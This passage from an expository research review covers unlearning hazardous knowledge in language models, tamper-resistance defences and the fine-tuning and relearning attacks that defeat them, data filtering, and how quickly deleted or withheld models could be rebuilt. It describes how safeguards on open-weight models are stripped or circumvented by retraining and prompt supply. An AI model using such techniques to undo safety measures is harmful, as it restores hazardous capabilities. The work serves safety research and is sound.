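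The best remedy for most of these problems is to compare the unlearned model with one that was never taught the material, as Jain and colleagues did, and count only what the unlearned model gains beyond it. In one experiment, Proud and Fram reset the parts of a tiny model that represented certain names, and its recall of facts about them fell to 6 percent. Transplanting the same parts from a similar model brought recall back to 82 percent. This recovery isn't proof that the facts had survived elsewhere in the network, because many of them came with the transplant, which also raised recall from 3 to 60 percent in a model whose training had left those names out.

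*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) applies this comparison to a public collection of 398 unlearned models. It measures how accessible the removed knowledge still is inside each model, then attacks the model and subtracts what a model that was never taught the material gains from the same attack. The internal measurement, taken before the attack, predicted how much knowledge would come back, with a correlation of 0.71 in one version of the analysis. Models that do equally badly on questions about the removed material can therefore differ in latent capacity, and testers may be able to detect some of the difference before anyone attacks. Making the never-taught model takes few resources when the facts are invented, but for hazardous biology a developer would have to pretrain a second model on data that leaves the subject out.

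## Can a model be made slow to relearn?

Retraining has usually brought back most of what unlearning removed, often after a few examples. Nobody can make recovery impossible for a person who has the weights, so researchers have tried to make it slow and expensive. Some harden a finished model so that retraining works badly. Others build the model so that it never learns the dangerous material, or stores it in a part that the developer can cut out. Keeping the knowledge out has so far worked much better than hardening, although a user can still supply the missing facts in a prompt.

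These studies measure retraining in tokens of text or in steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. Step counts from different studies are only roughly comparable because the batches differ in size and content.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

Ordinary unlearning rewards a model for doing badly on hazardous text today. Nothing in its loss depends on what happens after someone retrains the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to correct this with a method called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates a short harmful fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. In outline,

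total loss = average harm after a simulated attack + α × retain loss

where the retain loss and α work as they do in ordinary unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, when a few steps had been enough to remove earlier ones.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a related method, SEAM, which aims to arrange the weights so that any adjustment that teaches the model to give harmful answers also damages its general abilities. The attacker would then have a model that no longer refuses requests but is too damaged to be useful.

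A developer can train a model only against attacks the developer has thought of, and this training takes a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments for that reason and because it was delicate. They also cite two earlier evaluations in which TAR did poorly at resisting fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

### Flat regions and minor directions

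Another idea starts from the shape of the loss. Imagine every possible setting of the weights as a point on a map, with the forget loss as the height of the ground. Unlearning moves the model downhill to a spot where it does badly on hazardous text. If that spot is a narrow pit, a small push takes the model out again. Fan and colleagues (2025) therefore applied a technique called sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for a broad, flat valley. In place of the loss at the current weights, it uses

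flattened forget loss = highest forget loss anywhere within distance ρ of the current weights

where ρ is a small number that the developer chooses. A model with a low value should go on failing at hazardous questions after a small change to its weights in any direction. The formula offers no such assurance for changes larger than ρ, and an attacker can keep training.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that flattening gave inconsistent gains and often weakened some of the model's other abilities. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which studies plateau regions of the loss, reports a more encouraging result for Zephyr-7B. After retraining on 60 samples, a version unlearned with NPO answered 63 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, about as many as before unlearning. A version that also had the paper's hardening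 answered 36 percent correctly. Retraining on 60 samples is a very small attack, so the result does not show how well the hardened model would resist a more sustained one.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause of the fragility in the model's activations. Across many texts, these vary a lot in a few dominant directions and only slightly in a great many minor ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly shifted the activations along the dominant directions. Retraining then reversed those shifts, often by more than 90 percent, and reversed much less of the change along the minor directions. Their analysis predicts that, for a given direction,

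share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the amount the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variation should take a hundred times as many steps to reverse. Xiao and colleagues therefore strip out the dominant directions before computing the forget loss, which forces unlearning to work on the minor ones.

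They tested the method the way Deeb and Roger did, by retraining the model on some facts and asking it about others. On biology, the original model scored 64 percent. Their best version scored 22.8 percent after unlearning and 26.4 percent after the retraining, which is barely above guessing. Its general exam score fell from 65.1 to 64.5 percent. This version combined three techniques, which contributed very unequally to the result.

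| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Biology score after the attack | Cybersecurity score after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic unlearning | 58.8 percent | 55.8 percent |
| With minor directions targeted in the loss | 57.5 percent | 52.0 percent |
| With an earlier technique, CIR | 29.7 percent | 37.2 percent |
| With both | 26.4 percent | 31.6 percent |

Most of the improvement came from CIR, which Sondej and Yang had published in 2025. CIR removes dominant directions from the weight updates themselves, so the table is better evidence for avoiding those directions than for the new way of doing so. The formula also implies that a longer attack would recover more. Xiao and colleagues argue that the minor directions would stay hard to recover even then, because the training signals along them cancel out, but their argument assumes a simplified, linear account of how networks learn.

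### Does it matter how far the weights move?

It would help developers to be able to predict resistance without attacking every model. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, proposed a simple predictor, the distance between the original weights and the unlearned ones:

distance = √(sum of the squared changes in all the weights)

They worked with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. In one experiment they made a classifier unlearn several hundred unusual pictures of airplanes, and its accuracy on them fell to around 50 percent. They then trained it further on the pictures it was supposed to keep. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the airplanes returned to nearly 100 percent, although the classifier had not seen them again. A classifier retrained from scratch without the airplanes stayed at about 50 percent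 after the same further training, so the recovery must have come from traces left in the weights.

The methods that were easiest to undo had moved the weights only a little. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to move them further, for example by adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the damage. These resisted relearning much better, but the most resistant ones also left the classifiers least accurate on new pictures. TAR, applied to the same classifiers, added no resistance.

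In language models, the distance the weights move during unlearning is a poor predictor of how much knowledge an attack can restore. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) points out that random damage also moves the weights a long way. The paper ranked 30 unlearned versions of two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, by distance and by how much knowledge an attack restored. The correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery.

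Their own measure considers which weights changed:

score = overlap of the changes with weights that matter for the forgotten text − overlap with weights that matter for the retained text

This score had a correlation of −0.78 with recovery. Some of the 30 models came from an unlearning method that Chen and colleagues had built around the same principle, which could have exaggerated the correlation. Without those models, the score's correlation with recovery was still −0.74, while the correlation for distance weakened to −0.10.

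Chen and colleagues explain that retraining can change a weight only if the training text activates the input to that weight. If unlearning disables weights that only the forgotten subject uses, retraining on other subjects will leave those weights unchanged. Retraining on the forgotten subject can still change them, so Chen and colleagues expected the score to predict less well in that case. The correlations above are more impressive because they come from an attack of this harder kind.

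However, the unlearning method also reduced general ability. Applied to Qwen2.5-14B, it cut accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, and retraining on retained text did not raise it again. But the general exam score fell from 78.8 to 66.8 percent. RMU barely changed the exam score, but the same retraining raised the RMU model's cybersecurity score from 47.9 to 55.2 percent. Developers may be able to make a model resist relearning by sacrificing general ability, as in the image classifiers, but few would release a model that had lost this much.

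### Tests that broke the hardened models

People who propose a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, instead took models that other groups had published and retrained each under a range of settings. They retrained the models on some of the WMDP biology questions and tested them on 255 others. A defence failed if the model got more than 60 percent of the test questions right within 510 retraining steps. All ten defences failed under at least one setting.

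| Model | Score before retraining | Fewest steps to pass 60 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B with no unlearning | 48.2 percent | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9 percent | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2 percent | 40 |
| NPO with flattening | 27.5 percent | 43 |
| TAR | 29.0 percent | 66 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model | 40.8 percent | 126 |

The step counts are averages over three runs. Flattening delayed relearning by three steps. TAR did better than most defences, and under one attack setting its score hardly moved in 510 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues may therefore have been right that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of the attacks they tried. But an attacker who fails with one setting can try another, so a defence should be judged by its worst result.

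Kuo and colleagues defeated the refusal-training forms of TAR and SEAM without retraining the models. The protected models, which had up to 8 billion weights, answered fewer than 10 percent of harmful requests before the attack and between 16 and 96 percent after it. TAR generally held up better than SEAM. Both defences guard against new training, but they leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in the weights, where other methods can reach it.

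Rosati and colleagues also built a defence and proved that it has a limit. Training changes a model's weights in steps that reduce the loss, and where the loss curves sharply, only very small steps are safe. Their method makes the curvature so extreme that safe steps are too small to achieve anything, while barely changing the model's answers. In most of their tests, retraining the protected model at a normal step size wrecked it within a few dozen steps. The method also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

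The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow training. Under standard assumptions about how networks are built, such a defence has to act through the weight matrices, and an attacker who understands it can spread the extreme curvature over a larger network until training runs normally again. The extra resources this requires grow only in proportion to the added size. In an experiment with a language model of 360 million weights, undoing the strongest version of the defence took a network about ten times as large as the protected one, which increased the time for each training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

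Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences can prevent accidents and discourage people with little skill or computing power, but would not stop a state. This helps if most misuse comes from casual users. Relying on them to protect weapons-related knowledge would be a mistake, because the most worrying attackers there are also the best resourced.

### Models that never learned the material

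Shankar and colleagues argue that true forgetting is the only meaningful defence when knowledge is hazardous. The most direct way to get a model that never saw hazardous material is to leave that material out of the training data, which is called data filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Another model generated a list of terms related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, used in the last phase of training, sent suspicious documents to a small classifier that could keep harmless ones. Screening all the data took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

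The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than a model trained on everything, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text, whereas earlier hardening methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a hardening method that scrambles a model's activations much as RMU does.

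They also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to retrain than an ignorant one. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. Creating the fairly harmless WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. This difficulty could stop a small group but would not hold back a state with its own weapons scientists.

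Rosati and colleagues' table seems to contradict this, since one of the same filtered models scored above 60 percent after 126 steps. Differences between the two tests probably explain much of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions right, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone and, in a second test, hid the options. Rosati and colleagues kept the ordinary format and retrained on questions from the benchmark, so their models could have learned patterns in its answer options along with some biology.

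The unfiltered model's score supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it soon after it passed 50 percent on the full benchmark. A filtered model that scores above 60 percent has therefore outscored the unfiltered one, and cannot simply have recovered what the filter removed. Still, the result shows that a filtered model can learn to do well on a test of hazardous facts quite fast, and the 10,000-step figure is not a guarantee against every kind of retraining.

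Other groups have filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small number of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge. Their models were far weaker than the leading ones, so their experiments could not test whether a more capable model would work out some of the missing facts from the biology it does know.

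### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A filter will miss some hazardous documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on documents labelled with that subject changes only the reserved weights. For some of the other documents, training switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

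The method can work even when some documents are unlabelled. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text about it also tends to change those weights more than the others. Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaked into the other weights. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left 20 percent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. With the reserved weights deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Leakage was lower in larger models, at least between 8 million and 64 million weights.

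For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They then retrained it and three other models on a mixture that included biology text, until each predicted that text as well as a model trained on everything.

| How biology was removed | Biology text needed to catch up |
| --- | --- |
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
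| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved weights, deleted after training | 92 million tokens |

The strictly filtered model comes closest here to one that never learned biology, and the model with deleted weights took just as long to catch up. The model treated with RMU needed about a seventh as much text, which indicates how much biology RMU had left in the model. Reserving weights also let the model keep more medicine and chemistry than strict filtering did, but training took 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

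Part of the resistance may come from the model being slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early so that both were equally good at general text, and the two recovered at a similar pace in the later stages. Their models were too small to evaluate on tests such as WMDP, so all the results concern how well a model predicts text, which may not match how useful it would be to someone.

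This method produces two models from one training run, which Shilov and colleagues count as an advantage. The developer can give the complete version to trusted biologists and the reduced one to everybody else. But the developer also keeps the full capability, and a thief who took the complete version would not need the 92 million tokens of training it takes to relearn that capability from the reduced one.

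Developers can also train a fresh network by distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model has unlearned a subject, the new one should also lack that knowledge, without inheriting the traces of it left in the old model's weights. Lee and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this with models of up to 500 million weights and retraining attacks of up to 500 steps. O'Brien and colleagues describe that work as a proof of concept and say it reached conclusions similar to theirs about how well such models resist retraining.

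### Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if a user or a search tool supplies it. Shumailov and colleagues made this objection to all knowledge removal in *UnUnlearning* (2024).

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. They wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Filtering removed the facts but not the ability to read about biology, which its designers had wanted to keep.

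Circuit breaking helped prevent models from answering these questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because it disrupts how a model processes such text whatever its source. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore compensate for some of each other's weaknesses, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend using both. The combination still failed when they both retrained the models and supplied the text in the prompt.

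How much this matters depends on where the text comes from. If a search engine can find it, the user can too, so O'Brien and colleagues reason that the model adds little. The argument is weaker if the user could find the papers but not understand or combine them, because explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best. O'Brien and colleagues' questions don't measure this help, because each can be answered from a single summary.

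For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. A developer could filter the hazardous knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. It could later cut off access without retraining the model. With an open-weight model, the developer can't control what users put in the prompt.

### Which results give a recovery cost

Few of these studies measure what it would take to regain a capability. Most run an attack of a fixed length and report whether the capability returned.

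| Study | What it reports | Type of result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology text needed to match a model trained on everything | Recovery cost |
| Rosati and colleagues | Steps needed to pass 60 percent on a biology test | Cost of reaching a fixed score |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Resistance through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Lower limit on the cost |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Safeguards intact after hundreds of steps | Pass or fail |
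| Xiao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Siddiqui and colleagues, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* | Scores after a set amount of retraining | Pass or fail |
| Kuo and colleagues | Share of harmful requests answered without retraining | Pass or fail |

A model that passes a relearning test can fail it when someone trains for longer or changes the settings, as happened with TAR. It is more useful to estimate the resources needed to regain the capability, because a developer can compare them with what an attacker is likely to have or with what it would take to build another model. The only estimates for full recovery here come from models with 254 million weights, which are far too small to help anyone make a weapon. For the 6.9-billion-weight models, the best available figure is the point at which the researchers stopped the attack.

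## How quickly could a deleted or withheld model be rebuilt?

When a developer deletes a model's weights or never releases them, others can still train a new model with the same abilities. The compute needed has probably been falling several-fold each year, so smaller groups can eventually match results that at first only the richest companies could achieve. However, estimates of how fast it falls differ enormously, and they cover little besides the final training run. Often the quickest way to regain the abilities requires no large training run, because someone already has suitable weights.

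### What determines the training time

Published estimates rest on one relation:

training time = compute required ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used)

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. The last term allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data or for one another. Berg and Ho (2025) assume in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed. A developer can halve the training time by doubling the number of chips, if it can keep them all as busy as before, or by using a method that needs half as many operations.

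OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, saying that people might misuse it. That August, two computer scientists from Brown University announced that they had trained a similar model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the withheld version in November.

The cost has since fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to a note by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reproduced in Willison (2026). Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's original training run took 168 hours on 32 Google chips and cost about $43,000 at 2019 prices. In January 2026 he could train a model in 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73, and it scored higher than the original on a set of 22 tests.

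Karpathy's figure reflects faster chips, a lower hourly price for using them, and better methods that need fewer operations, so it does not show how much the methods contributed. It is also the price of one successful run, using a procedure that Karpathy and other programmers had already spent a lot of effort refining.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers estimate it from records of past models' training compute, test scores and release dates. Some fit a statistical model to these records, while others pick a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it has fallen.

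In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects the main estimates, including two from papers Ho co-wrote. Another comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The highest central figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher.

| Estimate | Factor by which the compute required falls each year | Range |
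| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | About 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 95 percent intervals and others 80 percent. Most of the estimates also cover mainly pretraining, while Ho's guess covers all training. After two years, rebuilding a model would take a ninth of the original compute if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, but only a hundredth if it falls by a factor of 10.

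Some published figures agree more closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares estimates from Epoch AI and another research team with a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three imply that the compute required halves every six to eight months. Ho draws a similar figure from the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a general exam. That improvement implies that the compute required falls by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

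Ho still does not trust any particular number. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so there is little data, and estimates based on a few models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5¹² a year. Parker Whitfill raised a more serious objection, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". One of Ho's papers had assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Without that assumption, the estimated growth rate could be up to nine times lower, or it could be higher.

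Someone rebuilding a model only has to match a result that already exists. Scher calls this catch-up progress, and it can be faster than progress at the frontier because latecomers can learn from the leaders' models. Scher's data gave a factor of 60 by one method and 16 by another, and Scher settled on 20. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the results were too high but agreed that 3 was too low. The lower figures in the table are therefore probably less relevant to rebuilding, at least for a group that can copy from the leaders.

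### Why small projects may gain less

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient over that period, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better training data. Another part of the gain may occur only in large models.

The evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper that Ho discusses. It compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between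 the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

If this is right, companies achieved much of the measured progress by using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs. A group that can only afford small runs would get little of that progress. But the paper's largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ operations is a very long extrapolation, as Ho points out.

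GPT-2 fits this account. The cost of training it fell by a factor of 2.5 a year even with cheaper and faster chips included, which is less than any central estimate in the table for methods alone. This is only one case, and GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest improvement.

A small group would also struggle to make such progress itself. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so developers need a lot of compute just to find out what works. Whitfill and colleagues build this into a formula:

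rate of algorithmic progress ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is how good the methods already are, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find as the methods improve. Under this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The formula leaves out researchers, but when Whitfill and colleagues added them, growth still fell by about 45 percent. A group without much compute would therefore depend on methods that others had tested and published.

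### Chips and power

The supply of chips is growing quickly too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The total stock, which includes older chips, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts its latest annual growth at 2.6-fold. Any chips that pile up unused during a pause, an effect known as overhang, would make rebuilding faster still.

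By early 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and would have drawn over 10 gigawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents and concludes that most AI compute is probably not used for frontier work. Many of the chips needed to rebuild a leading model are therefore already in other organisations' data centres.

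A deleted model would be much easier to rebuild in some countries than in others, because AI compute is very unevenly spread. Since 2022, about 72 percent of it has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power a US government AI project could have if it pooled the private sector's chips and spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Apollo programme at its peak. It could have around 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. A 100-day training run could then use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training.

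Such a project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average electricity use of 5.7 gigawatts. Berg and Ho think the government could find this much power, since companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. They expect chips to run short before power. They do not predict that the project will happen, and they acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips. Repeating GPT-4 would take a far smaller project, and a secret project would also have to be much smaller.

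### Weights that already exist

Deleting a closed model cannot reduce the capabilities available to people below those of the best open-weight model, because they can download that one instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones. The average lag was four months in May 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model as of October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier.

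If every closed model had vanished that October, anyone with enough chips could still have used an AI with roughly the cyber skills of the best models of the previous spring. Those skills are considerable. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM-5.3 compromised six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that users had not yet received. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

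An apparently large lead can shrink quickly. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). However, general benchmarks may understate the gap in a particular dangerous capability. Epoch AI's October measurement of the cyber gap is still near the lower end of Amodei's range. The lag in biology could be different, especially if developers filter out hazardous text before training.

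The floor rises only while companies keep publishing, and it would stay where it was if they all stopped. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, describes how Alibaba and Meta have leaned towards closed releases while Baidu has moved towards open ones.

Developers also keep models that they have taken out of service. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, partly so that it could make them available again. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would keep the weights on a hard drive for historians. A developer that has kept the weights could bring a model back without any training, as soon as it had chips free to run it. Both statements are about ordinary retirement, however, and a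 company might treat a model it considered dangerous differently.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation also lets a developer copy abilities from a stronger model that someone else paid to train. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho estimates how much compute distillation saves. Training Qwen models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ho guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities.

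Smaller models copied less of R1's performance.

| Model | GPQA | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 percent | 97.3 percent |
| Copy with 32 billion weights | 62.1 percent | 94.3 percent |
| Copy with 7 billion weights | 49.1 percent | 92.8 percent |
| Copy with 1.5 billion weights | 33.8 percent | 83.9 percent |

The smallest copy kept most of R1's mathematical performance but did little better than guessing on the four-option science questions. Ho also observes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that involve recalling a lot of knowledge. Distillation may therefore be a better way to regain a narrow skill than a broad store of facts. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and did not fully explain Chinese developers' progress.

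Withholding a model does block this shortcut, because nobody can collect answers from a model that its developer never offers to the public. Ho expects that leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers. Deleting a model after a public release is less effective, because outsiders may already have saved many of its answers.

### AI help with the research

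Most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on models from 2025 or earlier, when AI did less of the research. To find out how much difference AI now makes, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

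The published evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Readers can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

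METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration so far. That fits poorly with Whitfill and colleagues' formula, in which progress depends on compute, although compute for experiments could have grown faster than compute for training. Whitfill and colleagues had warned that their formula would stop working if AI researchers began driving progress by themselves.

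Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further than METR's report and judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but based this on its expectations for future models.

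The speed-up would not help everyone equally. METR measured it at a company that has some of the world's best models, including unreleased ones, and enough chips to run them in large numbers. Outsiders would have to use weaker models or pay for access. But they are getting more help too, because the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A company that deleted its best model could not use that model to help rebuild it, but could still use the previous one.

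### Repeating a result and reaching it first

The first developer to reach a capability does not know whether an approach will work or how much compute it will take, but later developers at least know that the result is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies released similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

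Ho reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training, even though they often follow methods that the leaders developed first. A new run might take another three months even if they knew exactly what to do. The training-time relation leaves out experiments and failed runs.

It also leaves out data. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on data and practice tasks for their models, and the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion. If better data accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, a newcomer cannot get that part of the gain just by reading papers about methods.

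The relation also leaves out staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic typically earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Even experienced staff can face delays. According to Berg and Ho, GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and much more human effort than the company expected.

These omissions matter least for a developer that has deleted its own model. It still has the data, the code, the records of failed experiments and the people who ran them, so rebuilding might not cost much more than the final run. An outsider would have to buy or recreate most of that. If the developer also destroyed its data and its team broke up, it would lose much of this advantage, as NNSA did when it had to relearn how to make Fogbank.

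## What does a pause in AI development leave in place?

A pause leaves more in place than deletion does, because developers keep their weights as well as their chips, data, methods and staff. The difference depends on what the pause stops and what it allows to grow. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants companies to wait two or three months before using a new model for AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would hold back new methods while the supply of chips grows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict large training runs and research, possibly for decades.

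All of them want to slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which speed up the research further. They fear it would lead too quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task.

### What each proposal freezes

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a speed limit instead. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. The rule would block only that use of the new model, so the company would keep the model's weights and could continue its research with the previous model and keep buying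 chips.

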